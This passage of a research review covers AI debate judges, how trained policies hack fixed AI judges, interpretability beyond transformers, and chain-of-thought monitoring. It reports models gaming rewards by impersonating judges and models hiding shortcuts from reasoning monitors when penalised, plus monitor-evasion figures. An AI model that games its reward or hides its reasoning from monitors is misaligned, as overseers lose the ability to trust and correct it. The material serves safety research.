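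Even so, GPT-4o without a persona agreed with the human verdict in only 68% of debates, compared with the 58% expected if their mistakes had been unrelated. In the rest, one judge was right and the other wrong. A debater who learned which falsehoods work on GPT-4o would not automatically know which ones work on people.

### More than one judge

Carro and colleagues also combined their human judges' answers into jury votes. Debate raised the accuracy of a simple majority vote from 43.1% to 62.5%. When each vote was weighted by the voter's confidence, debate raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, the best result of any protocol with human judges.

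Weighting by confidence added about 3 points both before and after the debate, so the debate accounts for the 19-point gain with or without weighting. Discussing the question afterwards added nothing to what people had gained from reading the debate.

Panels of AI judges gained less. The researchers built most of them from three or seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, some assigned true beliefs and others false ones. Voting didn't significantly improve accuracy, and seven judges were no better than three. Requiring the judges to reach a consensus lowered accuracy from 49% to 44%.

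The copies tended to give in to the majority. When panels of three had to agree, minority judges changed their answers 54% of the time and majority judges 5%. Being right didn't help minority judges much. When consensus was optional, those assigned true beliefs abandoned the correct answer in 26% of cases, while those assigned false beliefs adopted it in 18%.

Panels that mixed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did better. In mixed panels of seven, discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64%. This fits the theoretical argument that a jury helps only if its members make different mistakes. The mixed judges also had different personas, so the benefit may come from the personas rather than the models. If it does come from the models, judges can apparently differ enough without being chosen for their architecture.

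### AI advocates and human audiences

People will judge debates between systems that argue better than any human they have argued with. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. Elite competitive debaters, who had prepared for hours and could win cash prizes, moved people's agreement with a policy by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and AI moved it by 4.6 points more. In a test with real money, AI raised donations to a children's charity by 21 pence for each £1 available, while professional fundraisers raised them by 7 pence.

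The advantage seems to come from quantity. The AI systems replied at once with almost 300 words, whereas debaters took a minute and a half to write about 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims. People could hardly tell when their partner was making things up.

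The opinion changes mostly faded. Among people surveyed again five to ten months later, AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. This is reassuring for elections but less so for oversight, where a judge's verdict can become a training reward within seconds.

Zhao and colleagues found that language models have a weakness for long messages. Hackenburg and colleagues found a similar weakness in people, so it does not require a transformer's attention mechanism. The two weaknesses may not be identical, since claims mattered more to people than words did, while random tokens were enough to sway a model. Transformers also differ from one another. In Suttle and Lillis's cases, the four Qwen judges favoured the advocate who made more arguments, while Gemini 3 Pro favoured the one who made fewer. Limiting both sides to the same number of words is a sensible precaution with any judge, and limiting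 the number of claims might be a better one.

How much AI persuades people depends heavily on the situation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots. One chatbot covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, it had moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21. The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because chatbots can't make people sit through an argument. A debate judge has agreed to hear the arguments, so the larger figure is more relevant to oversight.

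### Size, reasoning and architecture

As in Sun and colleagues' grading test, differences between people and language models are weak evidence about architecture, because the two differ in many other ways. In Carro and colleagues' debates, for example, the human and AI judges also differed in how accurate they were at the start.

The spread among AI judges is more informative, because DeepSeek, Qwen3 and Mistral models are all transformers, yet their population persuadability in the legal cases covers most of the range across all 20 judges. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of giving in to a lone advocate rose from 11% to 55% when the prompt included its earlier answer. Architecture cannot account for that difference, since the network was the same. A state-space model could still be more or less persuadable than a similarly trained transformer, but knowing that a judge is a transformer does little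 to predict how persuadable it is.

Size predicts persuadability better, though not reliably. When models faced a single advocate and couldn't see their earlier answers, the large closed ones changed their verdicts 7% to 19% of the time and the small closed ones 29% to 82%. But DeepSeek's large model changed its verdict about three-quarters of the time, more often than Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. Training seems the likeliest explanation for the rest of the difference, but the experiment did not vary it separately.

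With two advocates, the effect of size partly reverses. Qwen3-32B was more persuadable than Qwen3-8B, probably because it was better at recognising the stronger argument. One should therefore expect a weak judge to become somewhat more persuadable as it improves, before it is good enough to rely on its own analysis.

Reasoning has similarly mixed effects on how easily models are persuaded. Zhao and colleagues found that thinking first made models harder to talk out of correct answers. In Suttle and Lillis's lone-advocate tests, models were less persuadable with more reasoning in only 19 of 30 comparisons, where 15 would be expected by chance. With two advocates, more reasoning usually made the large closed models slightly less persuadable and several smaller models more persuadable. Only one of these differences was statistically significant.

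Suttle and Lillis have published their prompts and arguments, so researchers could give the same cases to a state-space judge and a transformer trained on the same data. The order test would be especially interesting because a state-space model's memory of earlier text can fade as it reads, which might make it favour whichever side speaks last. Five of the transformer-era judges also lean that way, so this lean would count as an effect of architecture only if the matched transformer did not show it.

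## Training a model to win over a fixed judge

A judge's weaknesses are much more serious in training than in Suttle and Lillis's legal cases, because a model in training learns from the verdicts and the advocates in those cases did not. Suppose a judge approves almost any solution that contains a certain phrase, and a model writes that phrase in one of every 1,000 solutions. A test of the judge on 500 solutions would probably miss the problem. But training would reward the model for wrong solutions that contain the phrase, which would make the phrase more common, and the model may eventually write it every time.

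A trick like this can spread faster than a skill, because it works on every question, while a model has to learn mathematics one technique at a time. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports some evidence of this. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge's verdicts provide the reward.) Models trained on a judge's verdicts lost less of their reward on new problems than a model trained on true answers, perhaps because the judge's errors are similar across problems.

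In a blog post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the researchers hypothesise that strong optimisation will find flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, unless something in the training prevents it. They tested whether a critic could prevent it.

### Adding a critic

Google DeepMind's researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed the same throughout training. The judge could solve 66.7% of the held-out test problems on its own. The policy (the model being trained) started slightly below that level and soon overtook it.

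In the baseline, the policy writes a solution and the judge votes eight times on whether the final answer is right. The policy's reward, $r$, is the share of favourable votes. In debate, the same network also plays a critic, which reads the solution and writes a short critique before the judge votes. The critic's reward is $1-r$. A third version rewards the policy for correct answers, which gives a rough upper limit for the other two. Those two use the true answers only to measure the results.

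| Source of reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and training on true answers. More importantly, the baseline's accuracy declined after peaking, while accuracy under debate stayed near its best level. Developers without true answers can't see when accuracy peaks, so they couldn't stop baseline training at the right moment.

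The researchers tracked judge hacking with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which compares the judge's verdicts with the truth:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{ad - bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}.$$

Of the answers the judge approves, $a$ are right and $b$ are wrong. Of those it rejects, $c$ are right and $d$ are wrong. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0. Suppose 75 of 100 answers are right, and the judge approves 70 of the right answers and 10 of the wrong ones, which gives a coefficient of 0.58. If the policy learns to get 22 of its 25 wrong answers approved, the coefficient drops to 0.09, although the judge's accuracy only falls from 85% to 73%.

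In the baseline, the coefficient fell steadily while the rewards rose. The policy learned to add comments that impersonated the judge or a critic, and was doing so about 90% of the time by 30% of the way through training. The judge's explanations shrank from 3,000 words to 500. Under debate, the coefficient stayed stable for much longer and the policy did not learn to add such comments, though it still took mathematical shortcuts.

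Part of the delay might come from slower training, because the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep debate stable and used only half of each batch to train the solver. A baseline trained equally slowly would show how much the critic itself contributed. The experiment also had only three baseline runs, four debate runs and one run with true answers.

### Limiting the critic

Debate worked in this experiment only when the researchers limited critiques to between 50 and 150 words. In preliminary runs without a limit, critiques grew much longer, the critic won on almost every problem, and the solver's accuracy collapsed. The critic already has an advantage because it speaks second and can adapt to the solution. The researchers think that debate training with current models will lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players. But a short limit may stop the critic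 from explaining a subtle error.

The limit did not make the critic honest. One version of its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, but its reward favoured attacking them, and late in training it rarely conceded that a solution was correct. The researchers argue in their post that a dishonest critic is acceptable because developers would deploy only the solver. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer who argues the case whatever the truth. This argument depends on the judge still recognising right answers often enough to reward them.

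The researchers also tried a weaker judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. The policy hacked this judge faster. Adding a critic helped, and letting the solver reply to the critic helped more, which brought accuracy almost to the level of debate with the standard judge. The extra reply made no difference with the standard judge. In the exchanges, the critic often invented quotations from the solution, and the solver answered in capital letters.

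Another test compared knowing the truth with getting a judge to accept it. The researchers trained a critic using rewards based on the true answers. The critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well when the reward depended on its own verdict, but it improved only slowly when the reward depended on convincing the judge of the truth. Elasky and colleagues found that classifying answers better than the judge was important in debates without training. A critic with this advantage may therefore still struggle to convince the judge.

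*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* contrasts its findings with a concurrent experiment that also trained a solver and a critic against a weaker judge. The solver's accuracy rose in that experiment too, but judge hacking got worse under debate. The critic learned to fool the judge with spurious objections, so the judge rejected more and more correct solutions.

The Google DeepMind researchers suspect that the problems in the other experiment were too easy. Its policy, a Qwen3 model, could already solve and judge most of them, and the researchers think this is why the experimenters handicapped it by cutting its reasoning to 768 tokens. The DeepMind policy still had to learn both to solve problems and to criticise solutions.

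The length of the critiques might matter as much. The other experiment's critic could write up to 768 tokens per turn, or more than 500 words, and Google DeepMind's critic also hacked the judge when it could write freely. Rerunning the Qwen3 experiment with a 100-word limit would help separate the two explanations.

### The gap between policy and judge

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* describes judge hacking as worsening when the judge is weaker than the policy. This suggests that how quickly judge hacking develops depends on the capability gap between them, but it might instead depend on the judge's own quality, regardless of which policy it judges. The experiment with the weakened judge can't distinguish these explanations, because weakening the judge also widened the gap.

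*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) develops a mathematical version of the gap account. It treats oversight as a game between a Guard, which oversees, and a Houdini, which tries to evade oversight. Each has an Elo rating for the game, and the difference between the ratings gives the Guard's chance of winning, as with Khan and colleagues' debaters.

A player's rating in the game, $E_d$, depends on its general ability $g$:

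$$E_d(g) = \begin{cases} E_{d_1} & g \le g_1 \\ E_{d_1} + \alpha(g - g_1) & g_1 < g < g_2 \\ E_{d_2} & g \ge g_2. \end{cases}$$

Below $g_1$, a model is too weak to play properly. Above $g_2$, extra ability no longer helps, just as two excellent players of noughts and crosses always draw. Between the two, the slope $\alpha$ is the number of points a model gains in the game for each point of general ability.

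Engels and colleagues fitted these curves to up to 14 language models per game, the strongest of which was a version of GPT-4o, and used Chatbot Arena ratings to measure general ability. They then estimated how often oversight would succeed against a system rated 400 points above the overseer in general ability. They assumed that a trusted model could oversee a somewhat stronger one, which would then oversee a still stronger one, and that every step had to succeed. They chose the number of steps that gave the best odds.

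| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right side | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot malicious code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-play | 9.4% |

The figure for debate is barely above the 50% accuracy a judge would get by guessing at random. In the other games, random play almost never wins.

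The debate results also don't fit an account based only on the gap in general ability between debater and judge. On most of the question sets, the judges' ratings rose with general ability but the debaters' ratings stayed flat, so using more capable debaters would widen the gap without making the judge less accurate, as expected if the extra skill of two equal debaters cancels out. A policy without an opponent gets no such cancellation, and none of these models had trained to win the games, so the results provide little evidence about how fast training would exploit a judge.

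### Twelve pairs of policy and judge

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) compared the two accounts by training policies against judges of different sizes and families. The policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and the judges had 0.6 to 8 billion. Wang tested 12 combinations on school mathematics problems. There was no critic, and the judge answered yes or no without reasoning first.

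To measure how deeply a policy had fooled a judge, Wang compared the share of wrong answers the judge accepted, $f$, with its share before training, $f_0$:

$$h = \frac{f - f_0}{1 - f_0}.$$

If a judge accepted 20% of wrong answers at first and 60% later, $h$ is 0.5. The *plateau* is the average of $h$ over steps 101 to 150.

Wang measured the judges' quality by AUROC, or how well their ratings separated right answers from wrong ones. AUROC measured before training predicted the plateau fairly well, with a correlation of −0.69, so better judges were fooled less deeply. The capability gap had a weaker correlation with the plateau, at −0.30, and the 95% interval included zero.

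One planned comparison went against the gap account. It paired a 3-billion-parameter judge with the smaller policy and a 7-billion-parameter judge with the larger one. The 3-billion judge had the bigger lead over its policy in both size and measured skill, so on the gap account it should have taken at least as long to fool. Instead, its policy reached an $h$ of 0.5 after about 26 steps, compared with 90 for the other policy, a ratio of 3.5. With a threshold of 0.3, the ratio was 2.6.

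Judges of similar size also differed widely. Against the smaller policy, the plateau was 0.37 for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.67 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.85 for OLMo-2-7B. All three are transformers, so the transformer architecture alone evidently doesn't determine how deeply a policy can fool a judge. Within each family, the larger judge was fooled less deeply.

The policies gained little real skill from this training. When the smaller policy was trained against the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the judge's approval of its answers rose from 57% to 91%, while their accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. The mistakes were often ordinary. In one solution that the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted, the policy correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

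Wang can't formally separate the two accounts. For a given policy, the judge with the higher AUROC also has the larger lead, so the two measures can be distinguished only by comparing policies, and there were just two. Each combination had two to four runs. Both policies are tiny by current standards, and all the problems came from one dataset.

The experiment also provides little evidence about judges weaker than the policy, the case that matters most for overseeing advanced AI. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it solved problems about as well. It also came from a different model family. Both it and the judge Wang compared it with were fooled almost completely.

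### When a better judge is easier to exploit

A judge that scores well on a test may still be easy to exploit in training. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that models were more accurate than fixed rules at checking mathematical answers but more vulnerable to reward hacking.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, offer an explanation. A policy can exploit a flaw in the judge only if it sometimes writes the kind of answer that triggers the flaw. The expected number of rewards from a flaw in each training step is

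$$N \times p \times \text{FPR},$$

where $N$ is the number of answers per step, $p$ is how often the policy writes that kind of answer, and FPR is how often the judge accepts it. The researchers used fine-tuning to make a small policy produce 14 kinds of bad answer at different rates, then trained it against several judges. In all 12 main runs in which the policy began to exploit a judge, the flaw it exploited first had the highest product. The flaw that the judge accepted most often came first in only six.

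Lyu and colleagues compared a judge that was 97.9% accurate with one that was 93.3% accurate, using the same starting policies. On hard problems, the policy exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate judge in only one, because the more accurate judge accepted the relevant bad answers more often.

The formula also shows when a flaw may go undiscovered. With 256 answers per step, a phrase that appears once in 1,000 answers and works 90% of the time earns about 0.23 rewards per step. In the main runs, policies collected at least 234 rewards from a flaw before clearly exploiting it. At the starting rate, collecting that many would take about 1,000 steps, or fewer if training made the phrase more common.

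Whether the judge reasons also matters, but reasoning doesn't make a judge safe from exploitation. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained judges to imitate a stronger reference judge. Judges with and without reasoning performed fairly similarly on a fixed test, but in training, policies quickly exploited the judges without reasoning, and larger judges only delayed this. Policies trained against reasoning judges scored well with the reference judge, but partly because they had learned to fool it as well. One of these policies was a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, much weaker than the judges it fooled, so making the judge more capable than the policy is not enough to prevent exploitation.

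Changing how the judge works can help far more than changing its size. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained Qwen3 models on their own verdicts, which raised the judge's approval rate from 72% to 94% while accuracy stayed near 20%. When the same judge had to commit to its own answer before using the one it was judging, its acceptance of wrong answers fell from 71.9% to 1.2%.

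This remedy depends on the judge being able to solve the problem. If its own answer is independent of the policy's, it accepts a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake, so

$$\text{FPR} \le 1 - s,$$

where $s$ is the judge's accuracy at solving those problems. A judge that solves 93% of them can accept at most 7% of wrong answers, but for one that solves 30% the guarantee is only 70%. It will also reject the right answers to problems it gets wrong, which is the difficulty that debate was supposed to overcome.

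### Predictions for a new architecture

The gap account and the judge account both explain judge hacking by capability, but they predict different results for a new kind of AI. Suppose a company keeps its transformer judge and trains a much more capable state-space policy. The new policy should hack the judge sooner than its predecessor did if the gap account is right, but should take about as long if the judge account is right, because the judge hasn't changed.

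Suppose the company keeps the policy but switches to a state-space judge that has the same general ability and is worse at spotting wrong answers. If only the gap in general ability matters, nothing should change. If the judge's quality matters, the policy should fool the new judge more.

Lyu and colleagues' formula suggests a possibility neither account covers, that a state-space or diffusion policy could exploit an old judge sooner than a transformer would, even if it were no more capable. Such a policy might make kinds of mistakes that transformers rarely make, and the judge might happen to accept them. Developers could check for this before training by sampling answers from the new policy and measuring which wrong ones the judge accepts.

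No published experiment appears to have tested either account across architectures. All of Wang's models are transformers, and the Google DeepMind researchers list the similar architectures of their judge and policy as a limitation. Zhou found that wrong answers that fooled a Qwen judge often fooled Llama and Gemma judges too. Even when all three judges had to agree, they accepted 55% of the wrong answers after training. These judges are also all transformers, so a state-space judge might or might not be fooled by the same answers.

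Wang's design would test this with little compute. Its policies are so small that even weak judges could be useful, including Waleffe and colleagues' matched transformer and Mamba-2 models after some training to answer questions. If the two models had the same AUROC but the same policy fooled one much more than the other, the cause would have to be the architecture or some skill that AUROC doesn't measure.

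## Reading the internals of transformers and of other architectures

Interpretability methods work with the inside of a network, whereas a debate judge needs only the text that the debaters write. Interpretability results are therefore the alignment results most likely to depend directly on the transformer architecture. How strongly they depend on it varies with the method. Some methods refer to attention itself, while others need only the *activations*, the lists of numbers that a network passes from layer to layer. Both kinds also rely on general assumptions, for example that only a few concepts are active at any moment.

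Activations look much alike in transformers and state-space models. In both, each layer adds something to the list it receives:

$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + F_\ell(h_\ell).$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the list for one token as it enters layer $\ell$, and $F_\ell$ is what that layer computes. $F_\ell$ contains attention in a transformer and a state update in Mamba, but we can ignore this difference when using a method that only reads or changes $h_\ell$.

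### Three methods moved to Mamba and RWKV

*Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) appears to be the first systematic test of such methods outside the transformer. It covers Mamba and RWKV, another recurrent design with a fixed-size memory. The closest comparison is between a Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters and BTLM, a transformer with about 3 billion, because both were trained on the same dataset.

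*Steering* changes a model's behaviour by adding numbers to its activations. The researchers gave each model pairs of prompts containing the same multiple-choice question, such as whether it would consent to being changed. One prompt ended with the answer that showed a certain behaviour, and the other with the opposite answer. Subtracting the average activations for the opposite answers from those for the answers that showed the behaviour gives a steering vector. Adding a multiple of this vector while the model runs should make the behaviour more common, and subtracting it should make it rarer.

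Steering worked on the recurrent models without redesign, though often more weakly than on transformers. Across seven behaviours, it changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in Mamba and 0.2 in BTLM, a transformer, and it hardly affected sycophancy in either. RWKV responded less than a Llama 2 transformer of similar size on some behaviours, but more consistently.

The same subtraction also works on the state of a recurrent model, which gives researchers a new place to intervene. Paulo and colleagues computed a vector from the prompts "Use French" and "Write in English" and added it to RWKV's state once, just before the reply. When they asked for a story about dogs, RWKV wrote it in French. Steering both the state and the activations had only slightly more effect than steering either alone, perhaps because the activations already influence the state.

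The *tuned lens* estimates which token a model would predict if it stopped at an intermediate layer. Researchers fit a correction to each layer's activations $h_\ell$ and pass the result, $A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell$, to the model's usual output step. These early predictions improve with depth in transformers, and they also did in Mamba and RWKV. In Mamba's first layers, the lens mostly returned the token the model had just read. Paulo and colleagues attribute this to Mamba's use of the same matrix to turn tokens into activations and activations back into tokens. Some transformers do this too, so the difference has little to do with recurrence.

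For the last method, the researchers fine-tuned Mamba and BTLM to answer wrongly when the prompt mentioned Bob and correctly when it mentioned Alice. They then trained linear probes, the kind of classifier Sun and colleagues used to look for flawed reasoning, on easy questions with Alice in the prompt. They tested whether these probes could find the right answers to hard questions with Bob in the prompt.

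They often could. The best kind of probe had an average AUROC of 0.78 on Mamba and 0.75 on the transformer. When Mamba answered hard addition problems as Bob, its answers scored 0.31, worse than chance, while this probe scored 0.73. It was slightly harder in Mamba to tell from the probes' outputs that a prompt was one of Bob's, with scores of 0.76 to 0.82, compared with 0.81 to 0.85 in the transformer.

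The probes failed in both models on modular addition, averaging about 0.5. Neither model had learned that task well, since even their answers as Alice scored only 0.59, and a probe can't find an answer that the network hasn't computed. But a model can answer poorly and still contain the information. On multiplication, the models' answers as Alice were nearly as bad, but the best probe scored above 0.8 in both models.

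### Do the two designs learn the same features?

A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that rewrites activations as a combination of features, only a few of which are active on each token. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers hope features will be easier to interpret.

*Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) trained sparse autoencoders on two models of similar size that had learned from the same text, a small Pythia transformer and a Mamba model. It matched each Pythia feature to the Mamba feature whose activity correlated with it most strongly over a million tokens. These correlations averaged 0.74.

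Two further comparisons give baselines for that number. Matching Pythia with another Pythia trained from a different random seed gave an average of 0.76, and retraining only the autoencoder on the same Pythia gave 0.81. Changing the architecture therefore made features only slightly harder to match than changing the random seed did. Individual neurons barely matched across the two architectures, so the result depends on comparing features rather than neurons.

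The best matches were mostly simple features, such as one that is active on a single word or punctuation mark. Complex features matched less well, both across architectures and across seeds. A feature for deception would presumably be complex, and these models had fewer than 200 million parameters, so the averages are weak evidence of whether the features that matter most for safety would match in large models.

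Nagaraj, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, report much stronger agreement: 99.98% of Mamba's features "aligned" with a feature in a smaller Pythia model. They measured the overlap between the sets of tokens on which two features are active, $M$ and $P$:

$$J = \frac{|M \cap P|}{|M \cup P|}.$$

Nagaraj and colleagues' evidence is weaker than the percentage makes it look. The highest overlap for any feature was 0.41, and they chose the threshold for alignment, 0.35, after seeing the range of scores. They also had no baseline for unrelated features. Two unrelated features each active on a share $p$ of tokens have an expected overlap of about $p/(2-p)$, which is 0.38 if $p$ is 55%, so features active this often would count as aligned by chance. They acknowledge that their thresholds only describe the observed data and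 suggest that future work use random pairs as a baseline.

### Methods that refer to attention

Paulo and colleagues did not test methods for finding *circuits*, the groups of components that carry out a task together. Many circuits in transformers consist of attention heads, the separate units that perform attention within a layer, and Mamba has no attention heads.

A well-known example is the induction circuit, which continues a repeated sequence. After reading "Harry Potter" and later "Harry" again, a model predicts "Potter". In a transformer, one head records at "Potter" that the previous token was "Harry". When "Harry" appears again, a later head uses that record to find "Potter" and copy it.

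Wang, Ge and colleagues looked for Mamba's version by copying activations from one run into another, as Kale and colleagues did. They found that a convolution, which blends each token with the few before it, combines "Harry" and "Potter". Mamba then writes the pair into the state of its 17th layer and retrieves it at the second "Harry". The algorithm is much the same, but different components carry it out. The researchers don't know why Mamba writes the pair only after processing the token that follows "Potter".

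Copying activations between runs is a general way to test causes, so it worked on Mamba, which has no attention heads to search for. Researchers can sometimes construct a substitute for the missing attention. In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, Sunku Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) calculated how much each earlier token influences each later one through Mamba's state and arranged the results like attention weights. They used these weights to find parts of the network that seemed to restrict the flow of information, then multiplied the activations there by 2 or 5.

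Scores rose by an average of 8.27% across seven state-space models and six benchmarks, but the benchmarks tested skills such as answering questions, not safety-related behaviour. In the original Mamba, the method selected 668 of 768 candidate directions, too many to count as a narrow bottleneck. Amplifying most of a layer may improve its output without showing much about what the layer does.

*WriteSAE* (Young, 2026) redesigns the sparse autoencoder for recurrent memory. In several recurrent designs, the state is a matrix, and each token updates it by adding another matrix. An ordinary autoencoder's features are lists of numbers, so none of them can replace such an update. Young gave each feature the same shape as an update in Gated DeltaNet, the linear attention in Qwen3.5. He then tested the features by removing one of the model's updates, inserting a feature in its place and letting the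 model continue. At 92.4% of the positions tested in a small Qwen3.5 model, this disturbed the output less than deleting the update did. In Mamba-2, the figure was 88.1%.

For Gated DeltaNet, a simple formula predicts how adding a feature to the state changes the score of a possible next token:

$$\Delta \approx G\,(w \cdot q)\,(v \cdot u).$$

$G$ is the share of the addition that remains at the later position, $w \cdot q$ is how strongly that position reads it, and $v \cdot u$ is how much the content promotes the token in question. The median $R^2$ between predicted and measured changes was 0.98. A transformer that keeps a separate entry for every past token has no corresponding update to predict.

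The formula failed for Mamba-2, and so did attempts to steer its output. The substitution test also did no better than chance in a larger Qwen3.5 model. Young attributes this to how he trained the autoencoder. A method designed for recurrent models may therefore need changes for each kind of recurrence, and perhaps for each model size.

Architectural changes that keep attention can cause similar problems. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues, discusses mixture-of-experts transformers, in which each token passes through only a few of many subnetworks. Changing an activation in one layer can send the token to different subnetworks in later layers, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the change from the effect of the new route.

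### Diffusion models

A new way of generating text can also break a method even when the network is still a transformer. In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on the diffusion models Dream and LLaDA. Because a diffusion model works on text with gaps, they had to decide whether to collect activations at the gaps or at the visible tokens, and they trained separate autoencoders for each. They also had to repeat the steering at each of the 30 passes the model takes to fill the gaps.

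With these changes, the autoencoders worked well. In the deepest layer tested, steering the diffusion model Dream scored up to 0.38 on a measure that combines the strength of the intended concept with fluency, compared with −0.02 for the left-to-right model Qwen2.5. Wang, Jiang and colleagues conclude that diffusion models are often easier to steer. Dream's higher score may be partly due to their intervening at every pass, so the comparison doesn't show that the features themselves are better.

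### Concepts that are not directions

Steering vectors, linear probes and sparse autoencoders all assume that a network represents a concept as a direction in its activation space, so that moving further in that direction means more of the concept. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) reports a counterexample in small recurrent networks trained to repeat up to nine random symbols.

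The smallest networks stored every symbol in the same directions but at different scales, somewhat as 352 stores three digits in one number. To read the second digit of 352, you first have to subtract 300. No single direction isolates the second symbol, because every direction also contains traces of the others. The researchers call this an onion representation because the symbols have to be removed layer by layer.

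They tested the idea by trying to replace one stored symbol with another. The table gives the share of replacements that worked, by the number of values in the network's state.

| State size | Each symbol has its own directions | Each symbol has its own scale |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 87% |
| 512 | 91% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 94% |

All of these networks share an architecture, and even the smallest repeated 95% of sequences perfectly, but their capacity for the task determines whether a linear method works on them. This shows that a failed linear probe is weak evidence that a concept is absent. Csordás and colleagues studied only toy networks, so the result does not show that large state-space models store concepts the same way.

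The sparsity assumption has held up better so far. Autoencoders that rely on it have found usable features in transformers, Mamba and diffusion models, and Young kept it when he changed the shape of the features. But an autoencoder trained to produce sparse features will tend to produce them from any network, so their sparsity alone isn't evidence that the network itself uses sparse features. Substitution tests like Young's are more convincing. Barez and colleagues consider it an open question which findings depend on architecture and which reflect general properties of neural networks.

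### Written reasoning

Developers can also monitor a reasoning model by reading what it writes before it answers. This method could depend on architecture more than a linear probe does, even though it requires no knowledge of layers or attention.

According to *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), information in a transformer moves only from lower layers to higher ones while the model processes a token. To use a result from its last layer in further steps, the model has to write a token and read it back. A calculation with more consecutive steps than the layers can perform must therefore pass through the text, where a monitor may catch it. If a model fed its last layer's activations directly back into its first layer, it could reason at length without writing anything for a monitor to read.

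Replacing attention with a state-space layer would not by itself have this effect. In Mamba, each layer's state passes only to the same layer at the next token, so the top layers' results can still reach the lower layers only through the text. But developers could train an ordinary transformer to take its own activations as input in place of words. The risk comes from feeding activations back in this way, and knowing whether a system is a transformer or a state-space model isn't enough to tell whether it does so.

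A model that has to write out its reasoning may still not write it honestly. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. During it, words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of cheating in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

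A monitor that counted suspicious words would have shown a large improvement. If the signs in the solutions fairly measure how often the model cheated, the number of unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled ($1.26 \times 36.4 / 11.2 \approx 4.1$). In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change in the penalized run, where the architecture stayed the same throughout.

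How well a model can hide its reasoning also depends on its skill. According to thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, the finished model's reasoning is readable by default. Argon can often evade a monitor when it has a reason to, but doing so lowers its performance on hard tasks. This drop in performance gives some protection against evasion, though it may shrink as models improve. Cheng reports that the older Gemini 3.1 Pro controls the content of its reasoning better than any current model, and that nobody knew this when the model came out because no benchmark for the skill existed.

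The UK AI Security Institute examined the wider problem of overseeing more capable models in *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026). Its summary, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, describes 25 expert interviews and distinguishes between auditing a model before release, monitoring it in use and investigating incidents afterwards. All three would be harder if the model's reasoning were unreadable.

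### The capability and training conditions

Interpretability therefore depends on more than architecture. Some of the other conditions concern capability:

- The model has to have computed the information that a probe is looking for.
- It needs enough room to keep concepts apart, or the researchers need a method that can untangle them.
- For written reasoning, the task has to be hard enough that the model must write out its steps, and the model must not be too good at disguising them.

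Greater capability helps with the first two of these and hurts with the last. It also increases the compute needed for analysis. Barez and colleagues note that one circuit-tracing method can already take thousands of GPU hours on a model with 9 billion parameters.

A probe or steering vector may stop working, without any visible error, on inputs unlike those researchers used to build it. These methods also depend on training not rewarding the model for hiding what they read. Google's accident involved text, but a similar problem could arise with activations. If developers penalised a model whenever a probe detected deception, the model might learn to deceive in a way that the probe misses. This risk is not specific to transformers.

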